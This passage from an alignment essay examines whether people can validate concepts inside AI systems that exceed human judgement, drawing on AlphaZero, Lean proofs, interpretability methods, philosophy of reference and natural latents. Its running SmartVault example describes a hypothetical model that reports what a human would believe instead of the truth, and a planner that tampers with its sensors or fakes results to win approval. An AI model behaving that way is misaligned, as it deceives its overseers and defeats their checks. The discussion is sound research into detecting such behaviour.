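In the KataGo experiments, people already understood the concept and the program did not. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and they looked inside it for concepts that no human player had. They chose chess partly because checking whether an idea is useful is easier in chess than at the frontier of science or medicine.

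When AlphaZero considers a move, it explores many possible continuations and prefers some to others. The researchers compared the network's activations along a preferred continuation with those along a worse one. They then looked for a vector **v** that satisfied

**v** · **z**⁺(*t*) ≥ **v** · **z**⁻(*t*) at every step *t*,

where **z**⁺(*t*) and **z**⁻(*t*) are the activations at step *t* of the preferred and the worse continuation. Many vectors can satisfy this condition, so the method chooses the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute size, which tends to set most of them to zero. The resulting vector is a candidate for the idea behind the plan, in the sense that the preferred continuation has more of it throughout. (For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.)

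This method produces many vectors, and people can't label positions for a concept they don't have. The researchers therefore tested whether an early version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They chose a version that picked the same best move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on the rest. For the concepts that passed, it improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then kept only the vectors they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

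Finally, they tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12 and another only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

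In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The reason for the detour became clear only several moves later, when White gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. White stands better after this sacrifice because the pawn advance exposed Black's king, and the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved.

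A "correct" solution in this study is the move that AlphaZero chose, so the labels came from the system under examination. These labels are fairly trustworthy in chess, because game results show how strong AlphaZero is. But the grandmasters' scores measure how well they learned to predict AlphaZero, and only indirectly whether they learned something true about chess. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the teaching may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, and that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The study had four players, each studying different concepts, and Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept.

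The study shows that researchers can validate a concept no human holds by demonstrating that it helps a learner solve new problems. This works because nobody had a meaning in mind that the concept could fail to match. People do have a meaning in mind for "the diamond is in the vault", so a teachable concept could still be the wrong one. For example, the human simulator's concept would be very easy to teach.

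### Proofs that a machine can check

A proof can settle a question that nobody could judge, without waiting for an outcome or taking a measurement. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A person who cannot follow a proof can still use Lean to find out whether it is valid, if they trust the checking program and the system's basic assumptions.

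This became important in 2026, when AI systems began to produce research mathematics faster than people could read it. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI published 249 pages on 1 August containing ten results, each with a Lean proof, on problems that had been open for at least a decade. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Scientific American reported that the solution's Lean certification "all but guarantees its correctness".

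OpenAI's release of 6 October was much larger and less thoroughly checked. It contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, produced from about 4,000 attempted problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. The rest depended on human readers. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof could provide a label for a paper like that, even if experts cannot judge it.

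The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the revisions dealt with problems in proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Lean would catch a sign error that breaks a proof if someone tried to formalise the argument. But it can miss a mistake in the statement or its hypotheses, because it only checks that the proof proves the statement as written.

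For example, mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone writes this formally as "For every number *N*, there are primes *p* and *q*, both greater than *N*, that differ by at most 2." This would be equivalent if *p* and *q* had to be different, since two different primes above 2 cannot differ by 1. But the statement allows them to be the same prime, so it only requires one prime above *N*, and Euclid proved that there always is one. A system could submit Euclid's proof and pass the check without showing anything about pairs of primes.

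So someone still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches the intended meaning. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, because a statement of a few lines can have a proof of hundreds of pages. It can still be difficult if the statement depends on many definitions, any of which could contain a slip like the one about primes. If one does, the written statement is like a rival concept, and labels based on it would count against a model that understood the question correctly.

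Proofs also leave many questions without a label, because a search may find neither a proof nor a disproof. The search may also fail for practical reasons. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs a benchmark of open problems with solutions checked in Lean, describes an 18-page paper that cited a deep earlier result. Lean's standard library did not contain that result, so the formal version had to derive it from first principles.

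Most concepts also have no formal definition. Engineers could define what it means for the SmartVault's software to keep the door locked all night, and prove that it does, but the proof would assume that the hardware behaves as they modeled it. The transistor attack breaks that assumption, so the diamond could be stolen even though the proof remained valid.

### Answers that experts keep back

Another way to get labels is to withhold known answers from the people taking the test. Mathematicians did something like this in February 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems they had already solved. They encrypted their solutions and invited others to attempt the problems with AI systems. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the mathematicians were leading experts in their fields, and at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before they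 solved them. Scientific American reported that almost as soon as the mathematicians released their answers, experts were questioning several AI solutions that had at first looked credible. It later reported that in a second round with stricter rules, at least one AI system gave an essentially correct answer to six or seven of the ten problems.

First Proof tested AI systems, but researchers could use the same arrangement to test a method of validating concepts. Suppose a medical model seems to contain the concept "healthy". Testers with no medical training could try to validate it using only patients whose condition is obvious to them, plus any other checks they think will help. They would then predict how well the concept does on difficult patients, and doctors would reveal the diagnoses they had already made. If the testers had approved a concept that only tracked whether a patient looked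 well to an untrained eye, the diagnoses would show it.

The testers in this experiment are in nearly the same position as people facing a hidden-answer case, except that someone can tell them afterwards whether they were right. The experiment works only if the doctors are correct and the testers get no hints. Its results apply to more capable AI systems only if a method that works across the gap between lay people and doctors also works across the gap between doctors and the system. The method might not work for the system if its mistakes, or the plans it considers, are unlike anything that separates a doctor from a lay person.

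### Where no trusted answer is available

Premise 2 should therefore say that testers have correct answers only for cases that some trusted means can settle. This covers many more cases than people can judge unaided, and every added case rules out some rivals. The rest of the argument still works because other rivals fit even the larger set. For example, once the owner inspects the vault every morning, the results rule out "a person watching the video would believe that the diamond is there". But "the jeweller will report a diamond in the morning" still fits, and it is wrong if a thief leaves a fake good enough to fool the jeweller.

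Some outcomes can never be observed. The SmartVault's planner considers many action sequences but carries out only one, so nobody learns what the others would have done to the diamond. If the concept wrongly gives good plans low scores, the planner rejects them, and nobody sees an outcome that would reveal the mistake. Similarly, when a patient recovers after treatment, doctors cannot observe whether the patient would have recovered without it. They can compare groups of treated and untreated patients, which gives a reliable average but not a label for the individual.

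In other cases people can measure the outcome, but something may interfere with the measurement. If a wind gauge jams by accident, a second gauge will usually reveal the fault. But a planner that is scored on whether the instruments show a diamond will tend to find plans that affect the instruments, including any second one it knows about. Independent instruments and inspections that the planner cannot predict make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues' reason for not relying on extra cameras applies to these measures too.

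Some outcomes also arrive too late to be useful as labels, or would do too much harm. People will eventually learn whether a new material is still safe after thirty years, but not in time to decide whether to build with it. Carrying out a plan would show whether it causes a disaster, but nobody should collect a label that way. People can run small trials or simulations instead, but they have to trust that these resemble the real thing in the respects that matter. Where they cannot, they have to decide whether to rely on the concept before any label for that case exists.

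## Why looking inside the model still leaves the question open

When no trusted answer exists for a case, testers can still look inside the model to see how it handles the case. Friedl and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only training methods that depend on behaviour. The possibility of looking inside is also an objection to Premise 1, which treats every test as a comparison between verdicts and correct answers. Two concepts may give the same verdicts on every tested case through different computations, and a researcher who could follow those computations could tell the concepts apart.

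A network's activations are unlabeled. One block of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, has 3,072 activations for each word or piece of a word, and its developers did not decide what any of them would represent. Before researchers can trace how a model uses its concept of a diamond, they have to find that concept, and they rely on examples that humans have labeled to find it.

### How an internal item gets its name

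Researchers can look for a concept by fitting a probe to SmartVault videos that people have labelled "present" or "gone". The labels are the only reason to call the result a diamond probe, and they would fit a signal for "a viewer would believe the diamond is there" equally well. Some researchers fit probes without labels, requiring only that the answers be consistent, but they still have to work out which property they have found.

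A probe's success may also reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network represents. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) describes a long debate about how complex a probe should be. A simple probe may miss a property that the network represents in a complicated way. A complex one may memorise the answers, so its success is weak evidence about the network. Researchers proposed several ways of balancing these risks but never settled on one.

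Researchers can also start with an item inside the network and look for a name. They search a large collection of inputs for the ones that activate the item most strongly, and ask what those inputs have in common. This requires no labels at the outset, but a person has to supply the name and can only name what they see. If the twenty videos that most activate an item all show a diamond on its pedestal, a viewer would name the item "diamond present", even if three of the videos came from transistor attacks. The name can also depend on which collection the researchers search. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that the top examples for a single neuron can suggest conflicting names when they come from different datasets.

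Both methods find correlations, so researchers can go further by changing the item and observing the effect. In activation patching, they save some activations from a run on one input and insert them into a run on another. Makelov and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers save one component's activations from that run, then use them to replace the same component's activations in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably helps the model recall where landmarks are. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the researchers could decide that "Paris" was the right effect because they know where the Eiffel Tower is.

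The same judgement can go wrong in the SmartVault. On an ordinary night, setting the "diamond" item to "gone" should change the forecast video to show an empty pedestal. During a transistor attack, the same edit should leave the video unchanged, because the camera will show a diamond even if the real one is gone. A tester who does not know about the attack would still expect an empty pedestal, so they would reject an item that correctly represents the real diamond and accept one that represents only what the camera will show.

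### Trees and what people take to be trees

In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, the alignment researcher Leo Gao describes two things that an item named "tree" might represent. One is the procedure people use to decide, from what they see, whether something is a tree. This procedure will give the wrong answer for a good enough fake. The other is the concept of what is actually a tree. Gao tries to define this as the concept people would reach if they kept improving their understanding in ways they endorse, for instance by studying a biology textbook. He concedes that this process might never settle, might settle on something other than actual trees, or might take an extremely long time.

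Training on human text favours the human procedure, because what people write about an object depends on what they took it to be. If a plastic fig tree in a hotel lobby fools every guest, their reviews might mention "the lovely tree in the lobby". A model of how people judge trees helps to predict those words, which would be the same if the tree were real. Gao says his argument applies equally to images and video.

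Knowing the truth can still help with predicting people. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, which is about how far AI systems will share human concepts, pointed out that students' mistakes on a maths problem are easier to predict if you know the correct answer. The comment was about human values, but the point also applies to trees. If a few guests touch the fig tree and complain, a model that represents the tree as plastic can predict the complaints. A capable predictor may therefore contain both concepts. This helps anyone hoping to find the intended one, but it also leaves the researcher with two candidates that fit the labels.

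Using language to point at the intended concept "just passes the buck", as Gao puts it, because the model still has to interpret the words. Researchers could tell the model that they want to know whether something is actually a tree, not whether people would think so. But the model also learned the word "actually" from people, who tend to say that something is actually a tree once they have checked and feel sure. The instruction might therefore only select a model of a more careful person.

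Even a model that understood the request might be unable to carry it out. Gao imagines a person in a room with a computer that predicts camera footage by simulating molecules. The person knows that the questioner wants to hear what is really there, but still has to work that out from the molecules. If training never required a network to do this kind of translation, the network may not have learned how.

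One commenter expected this problem to disappear once models act in the world and people reward them for results, because a model that earns approval for cutting down a tree would have to learn which things are trees. Gao replied that the person giving approval can still make mistakes. The model might replace the tree with a papier-mâché one, and the person would approve.

A sizeable part of Gao's remaining optimism rests on the possibility that the concept of an actual tree might be useful in the model's own best account of the world, or easy to derive from it. But he expects a model's concepts to move further from human ones as it becomes more capable. Wentworth is more hopeful, and gives only about a 10–20% chance that AI systems will have fundamentally alien concepts where it matters, a view he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't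 be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI system, but that he expects much larger differences for concepts that depend on the thinker's own make-up, such as "easy to understand". On that view, researchers have a better chance of finding "diamond" than "healthy", if health depends partly on what people find painful or tiring.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers can make interventions more systematic through causal abstraction, which means writing down an algorithm and testing whether the network behaves like it. Sutter and colleagues use sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name.

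To look for this variable in a network, they train an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers. They reserve some of these numbers for the algorithm's variable. In the run on the mango sentence, they replace the reserved numbers with those from a sentence in which the first person gives, convert everything back into activations, and run the rest of the network. If the reserved numbers play the variable's role, the output should change from "Juana" to "Kristi". The score is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

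The algorithm also supplies the target outputs for training the map, so the researcher's own hypothesis about how the task works determines what counts as the right effect of a swap.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, any algorithm matches any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as sentences can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
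- Some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the map being unrestricted. If every input produces distinct activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them and then set new activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. A perfect score might therefore reflect only what the map can do.

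This also happens in practice, even without the last condition. Sutter and colleagues tested the mango algorithm on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, they got a perfect score on randomly initialized models of every size. They could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with the two smallest models after full training, even though those models never learned the task. The most complex map matched the largest model to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training, but the model only began to get the task right around step 3,000.

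Linear maps gave much better evidence. Their scores followed the model's real ability more closely and came close to perfect only once training was complete. But there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, so allowing only linear maps could miss those concepts. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Sutter and colleagues found linear maps intuitively more convincing in this experiment but said they could not justify the intuition formally.

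Testing on new cases provides some protection. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low, which suggests that it had memorised details of the training sentences. However, this check needs new sentences for which the researchers know what a swap should do. For a concept beyond human judgement, they could run it only on the easy set.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that more than one alignment map can link the same network to the same algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement between the two under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable.

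### The right effect through the wrong pathway

An intervention can also mislead without a complicated map. Makelov and colleagues show how with a tiny network that copies its input *x* to its output. It has three hidden units with activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is

0 · *h*₁ + 2 · *h*₂ + 1 · *h*₃ = *x*.

Unit *h*₃ carries the signal. Unit *h*₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit *h*₂ would affect the output if it varied, but it is always zero.

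Suppose researchers want the network to treat the input 1 as if it were 5. They can copy *h*₃ from a run on 5, which gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. They can also patch along the direction **v** = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which lies halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂:

**h**(patched) = **h**(1) + (*p*₅ − *p*₁)**v**

Here *p*₁ and *p*₅ measure how far the activations for the two inputs extend along **v**. They are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) to the original (1, 0, 1), giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 5. This is exactly the effect the researchers wanted, but the patch produced it by using the variation in *h*₁ to switch on *h*₂, which never happens when the network runs normally.

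Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences much like the one about the mango. They chose a block that, according to earlier work, contributed little to the task. An automated search found a direction in that block that reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although replacing all of the block's activations slightly increased the preference. When they removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later computation, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They also found a seemingly faithful direction in the running total that each layer adds to. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, which means that on average the model came to favour the wrong name, and the same removal lowered this only to 127.5%.

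In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to calling such results illusions. They had developed the search method that Makelov and colleagues criticised. They showed that *h*₃, the unit in the tiny network that everyone agrees carries the signal, also fails the removal test. Only 20% of its effect remained, so the output was 1.8 instead of 5. They also pointed out that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 Small changed the model's chosen name in only 4.2% of cases, which they counted as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters because several components often share one signal. The reply shows that the removal test can reject a good direction. But it does not refute the arithmetic of the tiny network, where an intervention with a perfect effect does not reveal which pathway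 the network normally uses.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) extended the warning in *Parasite Features*. They looked for a rule that no competent model of English should contain, in which the subject's gender decides whether the verb is singular or plural, giving "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are". They found a linear map for Pythia-1B under which swapping the subject's gender pushed the verb from singular to plural. The map had joined a direction that separates male from female subjects to an unrelated one that controls the verb.

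The same pattern appeared in a case that other researchers had taken seriously. A network adding two-digit numbers might use an intermediate variable for whether to carry a one. If so, swapping "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts to find this variable in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, used simple rotations and failed. Sutter and colleagues allowed a slightly more flexible linear map, and the swaps worked well. But when they deleted the two dimensions that the map had found, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. They call this strong but not conclusive evidence that the model does not use those dimensions to add, since networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The model may also represent the carry in a non-linear way that the map missed.

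The gender rule was easy to dismiss because researchers know how English verbs work. They would lack that knowledge for a concept that no human has mastered. They could still delete the item, as in the addition experiment, or check whether the direction that separates the inputs lines up with the one that changes the output. In Sutter and colleagues' examples, these directions were at right angles for both suspect features but not for ordinary subject-verb agreement. Such checks help show whether a network uses an item, but not what the item represents.

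Interventions may also put a network into states it would not reach on its own. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three popular methods and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution, even when the resulting behaviour was accurate.

### When the same computation runs in a new case

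Despite these problems, internal evidence can show that the same computation runs in tested and untested cases, which behaviour cannot show. Consider a network that people have tested only on sums of numbers below 57. Its answers fit both "plus" and "quus". Suppose researchers trace its working and find that it adds the units, carries if necessary and adds the tens, and that no step depends on whether a number is below 57. If they see the same steps run on 68 and 57, they have good reason to expect 125 before they look at the output.

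Something similar could work in the SmartVault. If researchers could reliably trace where a reporter's answer comes from, they could tell the direct translator from the human simulator even on an ordinary night, when both answer "yes". Premise 1 would then be false, and they could shift the nine-to-one odds that further tests of the same kind leave unchanged.

Looking inside the model could settle what an item refers to only if the researchers found the computation that produces the answer, rather than a pathway their own intervention opened. The same computation would also have to run in the hidden-answer case, so they would need a way to detect a switch to a different one.

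Neither condition is enough, because a computation can stay the same and still be wrong. A machine might accept a banknote if its ink glows under ultraviolet light. Engineers can trace every step and confirm that the machine treats all notes alike, but a forger who buys the right ink will still get past it. The human simulator likewise applies one rule on ordinary nights and during transistor attacks. So the computation must also depend on something that stays connected to the diamond in the new case.

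In the addition example, researchers can check this by comparing the network's steps with a definition of addition that covers every pair of numbers. They have no definition of "the diamond is in the vault" in terms of the predictor's activations. They might instead look at what the predictor infers from the item. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay on how minds come to share concepts, describes a concept of "tree" as binding to reality if it lets its owner recognise new trees and correctly predict their properties. By the same standard, an item that represents the stone should affect the predictor's forecasts of what a jeweller would find, not just of what a viewer would believe. This test would rule out the simple human simulator, but not a rival such as "the stone would pass every inspection that people know how to make".

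Researchers could also rule out that rival if they understood each part of the computation well enough to see that it follows the stone itself. But they named those parts using the same probes, examples and interventions, on cases they could already judge. Tracing the computation would show what the concept refers to only if those names remain correct in the new case. That may be reasonable to assume for a part that represents the position of a solid object, but it is much less so for a part that represents the physics behind the transistor attack, which nobody has a name for.

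## Guarantees drawn from a concept's statistical structure

Naming the parts of a model would be easier if each part could plausibly represent only a few things. If a researcher has a million candidates for "the diamond is in the vault" and each label rules out half of the remaining ones, about 20 labels are enough to find the right one. But according to premise 3, at least one wrong candidate fits every label that people can supply.

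Some researchers hope to deny premise 3 by showing that the structure of the world rules out such rivals. People would then need only a few labels to choose among the remaining candidates. Long before modern neural networks, philosophers considered a similar idea in debates about how words refer to things.

### Putnam's argument and Lewis's reply

Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, argued that it is far too easy to find something in the world for a theory to be true of. He imagined an ideal theory that is consistent, predicts every observation correctly and is as simple and elegant as anyone could want. It might seem that such a theory could still be false. Putnam's argument against this runs as follows:

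1. The theory is consistent, so by a standard theorem of logic it has a model, which here means a collection of items that makes all its sentences true. The items can be anything, such as numbers.
2. Assume that the world contains infinitely many things and that the theory agrees. The theory then has models of every infinite size, so one of them has exactly as many items as the world has things.
3. Pair each item in that model with one thing in the world, and let the theory's words refer to the things paired with their items.
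4. Every sentence of the theory is now true of the world.

This pairing fits every observation and makes the whole theory true, so Putnam asked what could make it the wrong one if someone objects that the speakers meant something else. He didn't think it would help to say that words refer to whatever causes people to use them, because it is just as puzzling how the word "causes" gets its referent.

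A simpler version of the argument only shuffles the referents. PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument* gives the example of "cat" applying to cherries, and adds that Putnam did not believe reference was really so unsettled, but thought a certain kind of realism led to this absurd result. In the SmartVault, suppose "diamond" refers to the pedestal, "pedestal" to the diamond, and "rests on" to the relation of supporting. "The diamond rests on the pedestal" is then true whenever the pedestal supports the diamond, exactly as before. The shuffled reading gives the right verdict in every case, so it is not a rival concept. No label could reveal the shuffle, but it does no harm to someone who only wants correct answers.

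Putnam's main construction is more worrying for interpretability because it starts from a fixed list of sentences. The labels from the tested nights are such a list, and a reporter has to read the predictor's internal state in a way that makes them true. If researchers put no limits on how the reporter may read that state, some reading will fit all the labels whatever the state represents, and that reading may be wrong about the next night. Sutter and colleagues proved a closely related theorem, that an unrestricted alignment map can match almost any algorithm to a network.

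Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, found the conclusion incredible and looked for the mistake. He accepted that the truth of a theory cannot by itself determine what its words refer to, so something else must constrain reference. Putnam would treat any proposed constraint as more theory, which people could reinterpret along with the rest. Lewis replied that describing a constraint is different from conforming to it. For example, a guard ordered to admit only people with badges will not admit a thief who has redefined "badge".

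Lewis favoured a constraint on the referents themselves. Most ways of sorting things into classes are arbitrary, and only a few follow real similarities and differences in nature. He treated naturalness as a matter of degree. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, green things a less natural one, and grue things a still less natural one. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting them to physics. The correct interpretation of a language strikes the best balance between making people's beliefs true and giving their words natural referents. A word can still have an unnatural referent if there is good reason for it, as "grue" does.

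"The diamond is in the vault" would presumably rank as more natural on Lewis's account than "a person watching would believe that the diamond is in the vault", because defining the latter requires describing a human mind. If both fit the labels equally well, naturalness would break the tie. But fit also counts, so if the labels contain enough mistakes, the human simulator's concept could be the better candidate overall.

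Lewis did not explain how to measure naturalness, and he expected some indeterminacy to remain. In a footnote he admitted that undetached rabbit parts seem almost as eligible as rabbits, if not equally so, to be what "rabbit" refers to. His reply also concerns the meaning of words, and a network might represent the world in terms of unnatural properties even if human words never refer to them. To use naturalness as a test, researchers need a version of it that they can check and a reason to expect the network's variables to be natural in that sense.

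### What makes a latent variable natural

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer such a version in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each describe the same environment with a probabilistic model. Alice could be a person and Bob an AI system. Their models may contain completely different latent variables, and Alice wants to know when she can be sure that a variable in her model is a function of one in Bob's. If it is, anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can in principle work out Alice's.

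Wentworth and Lorell consider two observable parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and write Λ for a latent variable. They make two assumptions about Alice and Bob:

- **Agreement on observables:** Both agents assign the same probability to every combination of values of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- **Mediation:** Each agent's latent variable accounts for everything that connects the two parts. Once the agent knows Λ, learning *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂:

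P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) · P(*X*₂ | Λ)

The remaining condition is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to determine the latent variable:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

A natural latent is a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy.

For example, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of gas in a sealed container at equilibrium. Measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is redundant. It also mediates between the chunks, because molecular collisions are chaotic and leave them with almost nothing else in common. The temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent.

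Other variables in the same gas meet only one condition. The exact motion of every molecule in the left chunk mediates, since it includes everything the left chunk could reveal about the right one, but nobody could recover it from the right chunk. The temperature rounded to the nearest ten degrees is easy to recover from almost any chunk, but it doesn't mediate, because a precise reading from the left chunk would still improve a prediction about the right one.

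### Two theorems about translation

Under Theorem 1, if Λ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and Λ′ is redundant, meaning it can be recovered from either, then Λ determines Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell explain that *X*₁ and *X*₂ both contain the value of Λ′, and all the information they share has to pass through Λ, so Λ must contain that value too.

A short calculation gives the same result when the conditions hold exactly. Given a value of Λ, let *p* be the probability that Λ′ takes a particular value. Λ′ can be computed from either *X*₁ or *X*₂, and the two answers always agree, so the probability that both equal that value is also *p*. But *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given Λ, so this probability is *p* · *p*. So *p* = *p*², which means *p* is 0 or 1. Each possible value of Λ′ is therefore either certain or impossible once Λ is known, which means Λ determines Λ′.

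Suppose Alice's variable is natural and therefore redundant. Bob's variable mediates by assumption, so it determines Alice's. If Bob's variable is also natural, the theorem applies in the other direction too. Each variable then determines the other, so they carry the same information and differ only in how they label it.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes how an interpretability researcher might use this. Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of a biased die, and Bob models them with a large neural network whose internals nobody understands. The die's bias approximately mediates between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, and Alice can estimate it reasonably well from either batch. If the researcher finds activations in Bob's network that mediate between the batches, they must approximately encode the bias, possibly along with other things. If the researcher finds activations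 that either batch alone determines, the bias must approximately determine them, though they might capture only part of it, such as how often the die lands on 1 or 2. Activations that pass both tests are approximately equivalent to the bias, and the researcher can establish this without anyone labeling the numbers.

Theorem 2 shows that natural latents are the only variables that give Alice this guarantee, unless she knows more about Bob. Suppose her variable mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂ and is a function of Bob's variable, whichever mediating variable he uses. Bob could use *X*₁, which trivially mediates because knowing it leaves nothing about *X*₁ to learn. Alice's variable must then be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also use *X*₂, so her variable must be a function of *X*₂ too. It is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

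A concept that fails the conditions may still have a counterpart in Bob's model, though the result doesn't guarantee one. Two people can share the concept of a birthday party without proving anything about its statistics. But Alice would need some other reason to expect a match, such as knowing that Bob's training resembled hers.

"Translatable" here means only that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's variable, and that function may be hard to find. If *X*₁ is a video and Bob stores the pixels, his variable satisfies the theorem, but finding the function means working out the concept from raw video. That may be as hard as the researcher's original problem. The theorem guarantees that the information is present, but not that a simple probe could read it or that the network uses it.

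### When the conditions hold only approximately

Real systems rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions. They measure most of the errors as conditional entropies. The conditional entropy H(*A* | *B*) is the average uncertainty about *A* that remains after learning *B*. It is 0 if *B* determines *A*, and 1 bit if *A* is as uncertain as a fair coin toss. A variable Λ′ is approximately redundant if H(Λ′ | *X*₁) and H(Λ′ | *X*₂) are both small. The error in mediation measures how far the actual probabilities are from those that perfect independence would give.

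In their worked example, Carol thinks every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so the bias mediates exactly. The first batch's median is approximately redundant, because the second batch usually has the same one. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that after seeing the second batch, Carol has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

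Theorem 1 then implies that the coin's bias determines the first median to within

error in mediation + 2 × error in redundancy = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

The 0.058 figure comes almost entirely from nearly fair coins. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within roughly 0.03, so the median is unpredictable only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. About 6% of the possible coins fall in that range. Each contributes close to 1 bit and the others contribute almost nothing, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

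The proven error can also depend on how researchers divide up their observations, because it grows with the number of observables. They could treat 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 observables, since any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the die's bias. Treating the first 500 rolls and the last 500 as two observables gives a much better bound.

### What the guarantee needs

Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂. This is doubtful in the situations where people most want to consult an AI system, because the system may know more than they do. The SmartVault's predictor, for example, can foresee a transistor attack that people regard as impossible. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* raised a related concern, that AI systems can learn from variables that people cannot learn much from. The reply was that the agents may learn from different sources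 and disagree about other parts of the world, as long as they agree about the parts the theorem covers. This is correct, but it limits the guarantee. If people and the predictor agree only once they set aside the transistor attack, the theorem guarantees nothing about the concept's value during the attack.

A natural latent may also not exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity has the same value when computed from *X*₁ as from *X*₂, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once that quantity is known. Many systems have no such quantity. Suppose Carol flips her coin only twice and treats each flip as an observable. The flips are related, since the second matches the first two times in three, but neither determines the coin's bias or the other flip. A variable that could be determined with certainty from either flip alone would have to be constant, and the flips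 would still be correlated after learning a constant.

"Healthy" has a similar difficulty. If *X*₁ is a blood test and *X*₂ is how a patient feels, some ill patients will have normal test results and others will feel fine. Health is therefore not redundant across these two observables, though it might nearly be across much richer ones. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes natural latents as building blocks that everyday concepts such as "tree" and "car" probably combine in more complicated ways. The theorems do not yet cover those combinations.

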